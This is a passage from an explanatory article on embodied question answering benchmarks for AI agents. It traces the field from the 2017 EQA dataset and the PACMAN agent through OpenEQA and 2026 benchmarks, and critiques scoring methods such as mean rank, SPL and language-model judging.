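# Embodied question answering as a test of AI agents, and the limits of goal-directed exploration

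## What is embodied question answering?

Embodied question answering (EQA) is a test in which an AI agent starts somewhere inside a building it has never seen, receives a question about that building, and has to move around and look before it answers. In most experiments the building is simulated, and the agent's body is only a position and a camera that moves with it. Das, Datta and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Facebook AI Research proposed the test in *Embodied Question Answering* (2017), wrote the first set of questions for it and built the first agents to attempt it. They had household robots and assistants for visually impaired people in mind.

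The test requires two abilities, finding the evidence and reading the answer from it, and a single final score cannot separate them. This is still a problem. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent built on a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and produces text) that reached none of its targets in 200 episodes but still answered 45.5% of the questions. The same model answered 45.4% with no images at all.

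### One episode from start to finish

The founding paper's running example is the question "What color is the car?" At the start of an episode, a simulator places the agent at a random spot in a 3D model of a house, say in a bedroom. The simulator is a program that draws what a camera would see from any point in the house. The agent gets the question as text, along with one colour image, 224 pixels square, of its egocentric view, which is what its own camera shows from where it stands. It gets no floor plan, coordinates or list of rooms, and the car is not in the picture.

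So the agent has to move. In the first version of the task, it could step forward by at most 0.25 metres or turn 9 degrees to either side, so looking behind itself took 20 of its 100 allowed actions. After each action, the simulator draws a new image. A person in an unfamiliar house would guess that the car is in a garage and that the way there leads outdoors, so they would look for an exit. The agent has to learn to do something equivalent, because most random paths lead nowhere useful. When it chooses to stop or reaches the action limit, it answers "orange" based on the images it has collected. The experimenter can then record whether the answer was right and, separately, how far from the car the agent ended up.

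The experimenter usually wipes the agent's memory after every answer, a procedure that Cai, Janga and colleagues (2026) call episodic in *Beyond Episodic Evaluation*. If the next question is about the sofa in the same house, the agent has to search the house again from scratch. Four recent agents that Cai and colleagues tested this way answered between 25.5% and 61.0% of their questions correctly.

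Roboticists say that an agent in this position faces partial observability, meaning that it cannot see most of the facts that determine what it should do. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, model the navigation half of the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The starting state is $s_0 = (x_0, y_0, \alpha_0)$, the agent's position on the floor and the direction it faces. An action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent never observes $s$ directly and sees only an image $o$. Two blank bedroom walls at opposite ends of a house can produce the same $o$, so the agent has to use what it saw on the way to tell them apart.

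### How versions of the test differ

EQA developed from visual question answering, in which a model is given a picture or video and a question about it. The model cannot choose what it is shown, and Das and colleagues identify this "lack of control" as the difference between the two tasks. An EQA agent can walk round an obstacle or step back from a confusing angle, but it can also wander off and see nothing relevant.

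Later researchers loosened this requirement of control. *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) defined the task more broadly, as understanding an environment "well enough to answer questions about it", and allowed two ways of gaining that understanding. In active EQA, the agent chooses its own path, as in the car example. In episodic-memory EQA, it answers from a recording of a tour that it did not choose. The standard example is a pair of smart glasses that film whatever their wearer looks at. In *Episodic Memory Question Answering*, the wearer asks where the glasses last filmed the keys.

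*Enter the Mind Palace* (Ginting, Kim et al., 2025) gives a definition that covers both forms. A problem consists of a question $Q$, a list of recorded memories $M$, a present environment $E$, a starting position $x_0$ and a correct answer $A^*$, and at each step the agent may retrieve an old image, explore, or answer. The problem is active EQA when there are no memories, and episodic-memory EQA when there is a single recording and the agent cannot explore. Only the active form tests whether an agent can find anything, because in the other form someone else has already gathered the observations. This difference is easy to overlook in a table of scores.

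Versions of the test also differ in their buildings. Designers make synthetic buildings with 3D software. These buildings are clean, and the simulator records the name and position of every object, so a program can write the questions. Scanned buildings are reconstructed from camera and depth data of real interiors. They look like places where people live, but they have characteristic defects. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments* (2018) shows warped flat surfaces, abrupt colour changes, and smeared textures around reflections in one widely used set of scans.

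The last distinction is between goal-directed and general exploration. In goal-directed (or task-driven) exploration, such as looking for the car, the agent has the question from the start and uses it to decide where to look. In general (or task-agnostic) exploration, the agent learns the place before it is given a task. *Theory of Space* (2026), a recent test of general exploration, scores how efficiently a model explores and how accurate a map it builds, and measures success at later tasks separately. EQA in its active form has been goal-directed from the beginning, partly because of decisions about the first dataset that had more to do with training than with theory.

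### The first dataset

Das and colleagues took their homes from House3D, a simulator built on SUNCG. SUNCG is a collection of more than 45,000 synthetic scenes that people laid out with an online interior-design tool. The researchers kept a home only if all three annotators judged its layout realistic, its internal area was between 300 and 800 square metres, and it had at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. The selected homes are large, averaging about eight rooms and 54 different objects.

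They did not write the questions by hand. Each question is a small program that runs on the simulator's list of rooms and objects. The program for "What room is the piano located in?" has three main steps:

1. Select every object in the house.
2. Keep only the objects that occur exactly once.
3. Put each survivor into the sentence template, and read its room from the list as the answer.

The second step prevents ambiguity, because the question "Where is the air conditioner?" has two right answers in a house with two air conditioners. The same test applies to rooms mentioned in a question, so a house with two bathrooms gets no question about what is next to the bathtub in "the bathroom". A further step removes objects on a hand-made blacklist, such as light switches (too small to see) and "decoration" (too vague).

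A question doesn't test exploration if an agent can predict the answer. If refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens, an agent can learn that in training and answer without leaving the bedroom. So for each question, the researchers found the answer in every home where the question made sense and measured how spread out the answers were. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 when the answer is the same in every home and 1 when all answers are equally common. They removed questions that scored below 0.5. They also removed questions that fitted fewer than four homes, because the entropy estimate would be unreliable.

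The filter still lets through questions that are easy to guess. For a question with two possible answers, the usual entropy formula puts the cut-off at the point where the more common answer is right in about 89% of homes, so a question where that figure is 85% would pass. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand et al., 2018) showed that the dataset was guessable, using models that read only the question.

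The authors wrote nine question templates, including ones for counting objects and comparing distances, but ran their experiments on four: the room an object is in, its colour, its colour in a named room, and what is on, above, below or next to it. More than half of the questions asked for a colour, and only 2.9% asked about a spatial relation, because most of the common relations failed the entropy test. The dataset, EQA v1, had 5,281 questions in 767 homes, and no home appeared in both the training and test sets.

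EQA v1 used these four because each names a single target object, so a computer can work out the shortest path from the agent's starting point to that object, and the agent can learn by copying that path. "How many rooms contain chairs?" has no such path. Because of this choice, EQA v1 mostly tested whether an agent could walk up to one object, and it left out questions that would have required surveying the house.

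### The first agent and its training

The conference version of the study, Das, Datta and colleagues' *Embodied Question Answering* (2018), uses the same dataset and reports the same results as the 2017 text, but gives the agent a new name, PACMAN, short for planner-controller navigation module. The agent combines four neural networks. One turns each image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the question, a third navigates, and the fourth answers the question.

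The navigator has two parts. The planner picks a direction and the controller decides how long to keep going. At its step $t$ the planner takes in its own memory $h_{t-1}$, the current image $I_t^0$, the question $Q$ and its last action, and produces a new action and a new memory:

$$a_t, h_t \leftarrow \text{PLNR}(h_{t-1}, I_t^0, Q, a_{t-1})$$

The action is forward, left, right or stop. After each execution of it the controller looks at the new image $I_t^n$ and outputs 1 (do it again) or 0 (return to the planner):

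$$c_t^n \leftarrow \text{CTRL}(h_t, a_t, I_t^n)$$

The controller can repeat the planner's chosen action at most five times. A navigator without this division might need thirty decisions to cross a room, while the planner needs perhaps six. Having fewer decisions before the answer makes it easier to learn during training which ones were good.

When the agent stops, the answering network takes the last five images, weights each by how well it matches the question, and gives a probability to each of 172 possible answers. It has no access to anything the agent saw earlier.

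Das and colleagues began with imitation learning because training by reward alone would have been very unlikely to work. An agent that must take a hundred correct steps and is then told only "right" or "wrong" cannot tell whether a failure came from misreading the question, walking the wrong way or not recognising the object. The navigator learned to predict the next action on the shortest path to the target, starting ten steps away in the first round and ten steps further back in each later round. The answering network learned separately, from the images along the same paths.

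The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts for itself and training strengthens whatever led to reward. This stage adjusted only the navigator and kept the answering network frozen. The navigator earned 5 points for stopping and answering correctly, plus 0.005 times any reduction in its distance to the target, so ten metres of progress earned 0.05 points. The reward therefore favoured reaching views from which the answering network happened to answer correctly far more than getting close to the object.

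### Results in 2018, and what became of them

The paper compares its agent with four simpler navigators: a "reactive" network that chose its next move from the last five images, a network with memory (an LSTM), and a version of each that also read the question. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, also steered the agent by remote control on a subset of the test questions. In another comparison, the answering network received the images from the shortest path. The three numbers in each cell below are for starting points 10, 30 and 50 actions away from the target. The mean rank is the average position of the right answer in the model's list of 172, so lower is better.

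| Navigator | Metres gained on the target | Ended in the target's room | Mean rank of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | −1.44 / −1.09 / −0.31 | 50% / 49% / 47% | 3.18 / 3.56 / 3.31 |
| LSTM | −1.10 / −0.74 / −0.07 | 55% / 53% / 44% | 3.35 / 3.07 / 3.55 |
| Reactive, with question | −0.94 / −0.63 / −0.06 | 52% / 51% / 45% | 3.17 / 3.54 / 3.37 |
| LSTM, with question | −0.48 / −0.59 / −0.06 | 63% / 53% / 45% | 3.11 / 3.39 / 3.31 |
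| PACMAN, imitation only | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 58% / 54% / 45% | 3.09 / 3.13 / 3.25 |
| PACMAN, then reinforcement | −1.05 / −0.52 / 0.01 | 57% / 56% / 45% | 3.13 / 2.99 / 3.22 |
| Human operators | 0.44 / 1.62 / 2.85 | 86% / 86% / 86% | – |
| Shortest path | 0.85 / 2.78 / 4.86 | – | 3.21 / 3.21 / 3.21 |

All four simple navigators ended farther from the target than they began, at every starting distance. PACMAN trained by imitation did slightly better. Its final distance and progress imply that it began its longest runs about 2.9 metres from the target and ended 12 centimetres closer. On those runs it ended in the right room 45% of the time, slightly less often than the reactive network that was not given the question. The human operators did so 86% of the time.

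Reinforcement learning changed the agent's behaviour more than its success. From the two nearer starting points, the retrained agent entered the target's room more often than any other agent, but it then tended to walk past the object, and it stopped on its own in only a third of runs or fewer. Das and colleagues say the overshoot did no harm because the answering network could still attend to the last five images. This is hard to reconcile with the distances they report. From the nearest start, the agent came within 0.24 metres of the target on average and finished 1.67 metres away. Moving between those distances takes at least six steps, so the agent's best view had usually dropped out of the last five images by the end.

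The strangest result is in the last column. From the two nearer starting points, several agents ranked the right answer higher than the answering network did when it was given the images from the shortest path. The authors' explanation is that a path built to reach an object need not give the best view of it. The shortest path ends with the object filling most of the frame. That is fine for identifying the colour of a sofa, but a close-up of a piano shows very little of its room, which would be easier to see from the doorway.

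The point about views is sound in general, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The gaps are a few tenths of a rank in a list of 172. The reactive network also beat the shortest path from the nearest start, 3.18 to 3.21, after walking away from the target without knowing the question, and it can hardly have found a better view that way. An answering network that relied mostly on the wording of the question would produce the same pattern. An appendix to the 2017 version also reports a result that points the other way. On images from human-steered runs, the answering network's mean rank was 3.51, worse than the 3.26 it scored on shortest paths in that version. People stop as soon as they can make out the answer, which leaves a more cluttered picture, and the network had trained on close-ups. The best view for a person may not be the best view for a particular model.

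The anomaly did not last. In June 2018 the researchers released their code with a larger dataset of about 9,000 questions in 774 homes. According to the release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *EmbodiedQA* page, the answers to colour questions changed from numeric codes to names like "brown", and the researchers later corrected some faulty shortest paths. The notes treat the shortest path as an upper bound on what an agent should achieve, except for a few questions about rooms. Given images from the shortest path, the answering network got 58.46% of test questions right.

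In *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering*, Das, Gkioxari and colleagues (2018) re-ran PACMAN on the enlarged dataset, where it now started 1.15, 4.87 or 9.64 metres from the target. After reinforcement learning, it answered 50.21%, 42.26% and 40.76% of questions correctly from those distances. Its accuracy was below the shortest-path figure at every distance and fell as the distance grew. From the farthest start, it ended 8.13 metres from the target. Their new agent, which broke a question into subgoals such as "exit room" and "find kitchen", ended 7.94 metres away from the same start and answered 44.32% correctly.

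Wu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that navigation was the bottleneck, because an agent in an unfamiliar house could hardly reach a point where it could see the target. They also concluded that the task might be too hard for the methods of the time.

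## What did later benchmarks change?

A program generated the questions in EQA v1 from templates, and each question concerned one object in plain sight in a synthetic house. Later designers dropped these restrictions, usually one at a time. Some of their experiments also show more clearly than the 2018 results whether an agent failed because it did not find the evidence or because it could not use it.

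### Objects that the agent has to open

To answer "Are there any apples in the fridge?", an agent has to open the fridge. *IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of the test built around such questions. Its agent can open and close fridges, cabinets, drawers and microwaves if they are in view and within a metre. The dataset has more than 75,000 multiple-choice questions set in 30 simulated kitchens, five of them reserved for testing. The questions are about whether an object is present, how many there are, and whether one object is in or on another.

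The researchers also guarded against guessing more thoroughly than EQA v1's entropy filter had. They rearranged the objects in each kitchen so that every possible answer to a question is correct in some arrangement. An agent that always gives the most common answer therefore scores at chance, which is 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on counting.

Their own agent, tested in kitchens that were not in its training data, scored 68.5% on questions about whether an object was present, 58.7% on spatial relations and 30.4% on counting. A small sample of people scored 90%, 90% and 80%. They also took far fewer steps, about 82 per counting question against the agent's 926.

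In one control experiment, Gordon and colleagues tested whether the agent's planner, which decides where to go and what to open, needs the question. With perfect object recognition and route-finding, the agent scored 88.6%, 72.5% and 48.4%. When the researchers withheld the question from the planner but still gave it to the separate answering network, all three scores fell to chance. They explain that without the question, there is no reason for the planner to open the fridge.

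That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence against general exploration. On questions about presence, the uninformed planner ended its episodes after 151 steps on average, compared with 619 for the informed one, so it stopped before exploring thoroughly. Removing a different part of the training, a signal about which actions are possible, also reduced every score to chance, so the system may simply have been fragile to train.

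### Several targets in one question

The first EQA agent answered from its last five images. That doesn't work for a question that compares the colour of a bedroom table with that of a bathroom sink, because the table is no longer in those images when the agent reaches the sink. In *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote 19,287 such questions for 588 of the EQA v1 homes. Six templates compare the colour, size or distance of objects, or the size of rooms. All the answers are yes or no, so the researchers raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, and models that read only the question then scored between 48% and 54%.

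Their agent splits a question into steps: go to the bedroom, find the table, note its colour, and so on, with a comparison at the end. A module called the controller watches the images and decides when a target is in view and which view to keep. By replacing parts of the agent with perfect information, the researchers could see where it lost accuracy:

| What the agent received | Questions answered correctly |
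|---|---|
| The shortest path and the best view of each target | 82.9% |
| The shortest path, choosing its own views | 69.8% |
| Neither, so that it found its own way and chose its own views | 61.5% |
| The shortest path, with a network that took in every image and chose none | 52.4% |

Having to choose the views lowered accuracy by 13 points, and having to find the way lowered it by another eight. In the last row, the targets had all passed in front of the camera and the network still did no better than guessing, so an agent can see the evidence and fail to use it. The eight-point drop is probably an underestimate, because each episode began only ten actions, typically 1.9 metres, from one of the targets. Accuracy was 72.2% when the shortest path took fewer than 25 actions and 54.9% when it took more than 70.

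Six years later, *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT-HM3D, a dataset of multi-target questions set in scanned homes. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o between five and ten images from a home and had it write questions linking several objects. A smaller model filtered out illogical questions and people checked the rest, leaving 1,587. The dataset was meant to make agents remember things from different regions of a home, but by the researchers' count, its questions involve an average of 3.66 objects and only 0.95 regions. With that average, fewer than half of the questions can involve two or more regions.

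An existing agent running on GPT-4o got 36.2% of these questions right. The researchers' agent, which keeps a searchable record of what it has seen, got 55.1% with the same model. They then took this agent apart, using a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B:

- With no record at all, it scored 34.3%.
- When the record was available for deciding when to stop and for answering, it scored 46.8%.
- When the record also helped to decide where to go next, it scored 51.2%, and the length of its search fell from 0.69 to 0.40 of the permitted maximum.

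So most of the gain in accuracy came from consulting the record when answering, while consulting it during the search mainly shortened the agent's path. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may sometimes answer without using anything it found, and that current scoring may be inaccurate in such cases.

### Scanned buildings, cities and faulty questions

In EQA v1 the test homes were new to the agent but the furniture was not, because the same 3D models of sofas and lamps recurred across homes. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (Wijmans, Datta and colleagues, 2019) moved the task to scans of real homes, where a test home can contain a lamp unlike any in the agent's training homes. The scans came with labels for objects and rooms but not for colours, so the researchers paid five workers per object to choose from a palette of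 24 colours and kept the majority choice, which was most often grey.

The resulting dataset, MP3D-EQA, has only 1,136 questions in 83 homes, of which 239 questions in 16 homes are for testing. It uses three of EQA v1's four templates, leaving out questions about what is on or next to an object because they were few and had predictable answers. It is harder in one respect, because a question may mention "the chair in the bedroom" in a house with many chairs and several bedrooms, as long as only one bedroom has a chair. In the experiments, an agent that only walked forward and one that moved at random were hard to beat in the original evaluation setting, which is a reason to distrust small differences between the navigators of 2018.

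By 2024, researchers could use a pretrained vision-language model instead of training an agent on thousands of template questions, which let them ask a wider range of questions. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced HM-EQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about scanned homes from the HM3D collection. A typical question is "Where did I leave the black suitcase?", with four rooms as the options. Some questions never name the object that holds the answer, so a robot asked for the time must infer that it should look for a clock. The robot gets the question and options at the start, can stop at any time, and aims to answer correctly in as few steps as possible. Explore-EQA, the method published with the dataset, uses the question to decide both where to explore and when to stop.

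Multiple choice makes scoring simple, but the options narrow the search, since an agent that knows the suitcase is in one of four named rooms has fewer places to look. They also make some questions easy to guess. Ren and colleagues give the example of asking whether the dishwasher is open, which has only two sensible answers. EXPRESS-Bench, from *Beyond the Destination* (2025), includes 777 recorded exploration paths for its 2,044 questions.

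CityEQA moves the search outdoors and expands it to the scale of a city. NoisyEQA, according to Yang and Fernando (2026) in *ERQA-Plus*, tests how agents cope with ambiguous or noisy queries. Most of the designers discussed above took care to remove ambiguous questions before testing agents, but an agent in someone's home would have to deal with them.

### OpenEQA

Majumdar and colleagues released OpenEQA in April 2024. It replaced the templates with questions written by people, and it dropped the answer lists so that an agent can answer in any words. The dataset has 1,636 questions about more than 180 real environments, mostly homes and offices.

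The researchers began with recordings of more than 180 environments. For 100 of them, they used the first 30 seconds of videos from ScanNet, a collection made by people walking around rooms with a colour-and-depth camera. The rest were HM3D homes, which have no recorded tours, so the researchers wrote a script to generate them. The script picks two points more than ten metres apart and follows the shortest path between them, stopping every metre to look around. The researchers discarded tours that spent long periods facing a wall. The main paper lists 87 HM3D homes and its supplement lists 63, but only 87 fits the total.

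Eight AI researchers then watched the recordings and wrote questions and answers, playing the part of someone who owns a robot or smart glasses. They wrote for seven categories, each of which ended up with between 213 and 263 questions:

- object recognition, such as what is on the coffee table;
- attribute recognition, such as the colour of the kitchen backsplash;
- object state, such as whether the microwave door is open;
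- object localisation, such as where the keys are;
- spatial reasoning, such as which way to turn from the couch to find the kitchen;
- functional reasoning, such as how to cool down the room;
- world knowledge, such as whether the house has forced-air heating.

Two more people checked each question against the recording, and the researchers discarded any question that either checker found ambiguous or unanswerable. Questions about where something is have many good answers ("right of the stove", "left of the fridge"), so the researchers collected four extra answers for each of these.

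All 1,636 questions are used for the episodic-memory form. The 557 about HM3D homes are also used for the active form, because the simulator can place an agent where the tour began. The tour shows that each question has an answer, but it also limits the active questions to things visible on one particular walk through the home. Unlike IQA's questions, none requires opening a door or cupboard.

The first results are below. They are scored from 0 to 100 using LLM-Match, in which a language model compares each answer with the human answer. GPT-4V was OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. The other two agents used GPT-4 with text instead of images. One read image captions, and the other read a list of detected objects and their positions.

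| Who answered | All recordings | Recordings of HM3D homes | Own exploration of HM3D homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a list of objects | 36.5 | 34.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4 with captions | 43.6 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4V | 49.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

Excluding the ScanNet rooms, which no agent explored, GPT-4V scored 46.6 on the recorded questions and 41.8 on the active ones. Its overall recorded score of 49.6 includes those rooms, so it can't be compared directly with the 41.8. Because of limits on access to the model, Majumdar and colleagues ran GPT-4V on only 500 of the recorded questions and 184 of the active ones. The 46.6 and 41.8 each have a standard error of about three points, so the 4.8-point difference is barely larger than the noise. The human participants watched the recorded tours and did not explore. The 85.1 in the last column is evidently their score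 on the recorded questions repeated, so OpenEQA has no human score for the active form.

The agents did not use the question to decide where to explore. They used frontier exploration, in which the agent keeps heading for a boundary between space it has seen and space it has not. The researchers then gave the model 75 evenly spaced images from the walk along with the question, as they would with a recording. Majumdar and colleagues call this the simplest baseline and attribute part of the drop in scores to long walks that filled the record with irrelevant views. The 41.8 is therefore a score for general exploration followed by a question, although the benchmark's efficiency measure rewards targeted search. It does not show whether an agent that used the question to choose its path would have done better.

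The scores also include some guesses, because when a model declined to answer, the researchers substituted an answer from a language model given no information about the scene. GPT-4V declined 12% of the time on recordings. Without the substitutes, its score on recordings falls by less than three points, and the score of GPT-4 with captions falls from 43.6 to 29.3.

On average, agents did best on functional reasoning and worst on localisation and spatial questions. The list of objects with coordinates gave no advantage over plain captions, though it should have helped with localisation and spatial questions.

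### Scoring the steps, or removing the search

OpenEQA gives each answer a single correctness score, so an agent that finds the right room but misreads the scene gets the same score as one that never reaches the room. Two 2026 benchmarks address this in opposite ways.

*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores subtasks as well as whole tasks. Its 307 tasks take place in 11 simulated indoor and outdoor settings, including a hospital, a supermarket and a village, and are broader than question answering. An agent might get instructions from a scripted character, inspect several objects and report to someone else. The navigation tools handle the details of walking, so the benchmark mostly tests planning. Each task has between two and 11 subtasks that evaluators can check separately. The best of 12 models, Google's Gemini-4-Argon, completed 67.4% of the tasks and 78.9% of the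 subtasks. The two measures can rank models differently. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 completed more subtasks than GPT-6-Astra (75.1% against 70.3%) but fewer whole tasks (58.3% against 60.3%).

Two further analyses come close to separating failures to find information from failures to use it. In one, the researchers gave the agent a complete labelled map at the start. GPT-6-Sol's success rose from 52.8% to 73.0%, so a large share of its failures came from not knowing the place. The much weaker GPT-6-Luna rose only from 14.0% to 19.2%, so most of its failures evidently had other causes. In the other analysis, the researchers sorted 835 failed attempts by six models according to what the agent had learned from the scripted characters. In 417 of them, the agent stopped before it had heard everything it needed. In 314, it had heard everything and still failed. The remaining attempts were at tasks that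 did not depend on such replies. The count covers only what characters told the agent, so in some of the 314 it may have missed something it had to see.

Yang and Fernando's ERQA-Plus removes the search altogether. It has 1,766 questions about 711 still images, mostly from robots' cameras, sorted into 12 types of reasoning, including spatial reasoning, procedural reasoning and path planning. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro graded them and sent weak ones back for revision. On a sample of 300, Gemini's grades correlated only modestly with people's (0.42), so the quality control is less reliable than it appears.

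Because the model no longer has to search, a wrong answer can only come from misreading the image or reasoning badly about it. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right option 83.4% of the time. It did worst on temporal reasoning, at 46.7%, while RoboBrain2.5-8B, a much smaller model trained for robotics, scored 73.3%. Yang and Fernando call this lead, together with a similar one in path planning, their most significant finding. But every temporal score they report is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests the category has about 15 questions and the gap is about four. They advise caution about the smaller categories.

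The table below shows the designs. In every dataset where the agent moves, it is allowed to know the question or task before it starts, though OpenEQA's first agents did not use this information.

| Dataset | Who writes the questions | Who chooses the path | Is the question known before exploration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQA v1 | A program, from templates | The agent | Yes |
| IQA | A program, from templates | The agent, which can also open things | Yes |
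| MT-EQA | A program, from templates | The agent | Yes |
| MP3D-EQA | A program, with colours named by paid workers | The agent | Yes |
| HM-EQA | A vision-language model | The agent | Yes |
| OpenEQA, episodic-memory form | Eight AI researchers | A person with a camera, or a script | No |
| OpenEQA, active form | The same eight researchers | The agent | Yes, but the first agents ignored it while exploring |
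| MT-HM3D | GPT-4o, with human checks | The agent | Yes |
| EmbodiedExploreGym | GPT-6-Astra, from scenes that people annotated | The agent | Yes, though instructions can change on the way |
| ERQA-Plus | GPT-4o, with Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Nobody, as the images are fixed | Does not apply |

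## How are answers and exploration scored?

EQA v1 was easy to mark because a program could check the agent's choice from a fixed list of answers and measure how far it stopped from the target object. OpenEQA is harder to mark because its agents answer in their own words, and a question such as whether the house has forced-air heating has no single object to walk to. Majumdar and colleagues therefore used a language model to mark the answers and adapted an efficiency score from robot navigation. The marking is fairly reliable, but the efficiency score has a serious flaw, because an agent that guesses without moving can earn full marks.

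### Ranks and distances

The first EQA paper scored answers by mean rank, the average position of the right answer in the agent's ranked list of 172 possible answers. A perfect agent scores 1, and a random ordering averages 86.5. The agents in that paper scored about 3, which overstates how well they answered. An agent that understands only that the question asks for a colour can move every room and object to the bottom of its list without having seen anything.

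Mean rank also doesn't show how often the agent is right. An agent that always ranks the right answer second has a mean rank of 2.0 but never answers correctly. An agent that ranks it first three times out of four, and ninth the rest of the time, has a worse mean rank of 3.0 but answers 75% of the questions correctly. Later papers mostly report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

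To score navigation, Das and colleagues recorded how close the agent came to its target, whether it reached the target's room, and whether it chose to stop. They measured distance along the shortest walkable route, so an agent on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close. These metrics score navigation separately from the answer, as intended. But they don't measure where the camera is pointing, so an agent that stops beside the target with its back to it scores as well as one facing it.

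### Success weighted by path length

Distance to the target does not show how directly an agent got there. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure that does. They were a working group of navigation researchers who wanted their field to report one comparable number. They called it SPL, for success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 w_1 + S_2 w_2 + \dots + S_N w_N}{N}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

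Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal in episode $i$, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The path factor $w_i$ is therefore 1 for the shortest path and 0.5 for a path twice as long. $S_i$ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 otherwise. To succeed, the agent has to signal that it has finished while it is near the goal, by default within twice the width of its body. The working group required the signal so that an agent that passes the goal without noticing it would not be counted as successful.

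An agent that reaches the goal in half of its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always reaches the goal but walks twice as far as necessary. SPL therefore doesn't distinguish an unreliable agent from one that takes long routes, and Anderson and colleagues advised researchers to report other measures alongside it. They expected 0.5 to be a good result in an unfamiliar building.

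A high SPL is hard to get by luck, because $S_i$ is 1 only if the agent has walked to the goal and is standing there.

The same paper suggests scoring exploration as a task of its own. An experimenter would give the agent a limited path length in an unseen building and measure the fraction of the building it covers. In a variation, the agent explores freely for 500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres before it gets a goal, and the experimenter plots how much the extra exploration helps. EQA researchers adopted SPL far more readily than these measures, though *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025), a study of exploration methods, also reports coverage.

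### A language model as the judge

OpenEQA's correctness score, LLM-Match, starts with a prompt. A language model gets the question, the human answer and the agent's answer, along with the extra human answers if the question asks where something is. It returns a whole number $\sigma_i$ from 1 (completely different) to 5 (a perfect match). Majumdar and colleagues take the average mark, $\bar\sigma$, and convert it to a scale from 0 to 100:

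$$C = 25\,(\bar\sigma - 1)$$

In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the question is who is standing at the table, the human answer is "woman" and the agent's answer is "Jessica". The example gives this answer a 3, so an agent that makes up a name gets half marks. A score of 50 can mean that half the answers were perfect and the rest were wrong, or that every answer got half marks. The judge isn't given any images or the agent's path, so it cannot check whether the agent based its answer on what it saw.

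To check GPT-4's marking, Majumdar and colleagues collected 300 answers: 100 from GPT-4V, 100 from people and 100 from LLaMA-2, a text-only model given no information about the buildings. Four people and GPT-4 marked the answers without being told the source of each. The researchers compared the marks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with the human marks was 0.909, and the people's correlations with one another were between 0.91 and 0.93.

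This is good agreement, but the sample mixed human answers with blind guesses, and almost any sensible marker would score most of the human answers above most of the guesses. On 100 answers from GPT-4V alone, the correlation was 0.88. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the marks are too high or too low. A judge that gave every answer below 5 one extra point would keep nearly the same order but raise the average, which is the score a benchmark reports.

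Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, and LLaMA-2's had 0.63. Majumdar and colleagues give 0.66 and 0.68, but their table shows that these are correlations with GPT-4. Rewording the prompt mattered little. The scores correlated at 0.95 or more whether the prompt called the judge an "AI" or a "Score Master", and whether a 5 meant a perfect match or merely containing the correct answer.

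The validation also applies only to the judge that was tested, and other researchers have since used different ones. Several of the papers discussed below use GPT-4o, and *Prune-Then-Plan* uses an open model, Qwen 3-VL 30B. The supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, the paper on the later AbstainEQA benchmark, repeats the experiment with 300 new answers. Its results support the use of GPT-4o, whose scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Three smaller Qwen models reached 0.80, 0.77 and 0.68.

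Research on language-model judges in general gives some reason for caution. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. It replaced the right answers to general-knowledge and science questions with wrong ones and told the judges to mark against those. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references and 49.8% after a random swap, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions.

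A judge has no prior knowledge of a particular stranger's house, so a direct clash between prior knowledge and the correct answer should be rarer in EQA. It could still happen when the correct answer is unusual, for example if the toaster is in the bathroom. A right answer to such a question is also the best evidence that the agent looked.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how five language models and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On answer quality, the models' agreement with the people was 0.418, which is 88% of the people's agreement with one another (0.474). On two more subjective scales, the models reached 58% and 66% of the human level. Most of OpenEQA's questions are fairly objective, but some are less so. For example, one question about a living room is what is special about the wall, and the reference answer is that it seems to be made of stone.

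### OpenEQA's efficiency score

For active EQA, Majumdar and colleagues wanted to reward agents that go where the question requires instead of touring the whole house. They took SPL and put the judge's mark in the place of $S_i$:

$$E = \frac{c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots + c_N w_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = 25\,(\sigma_i - 1)$$

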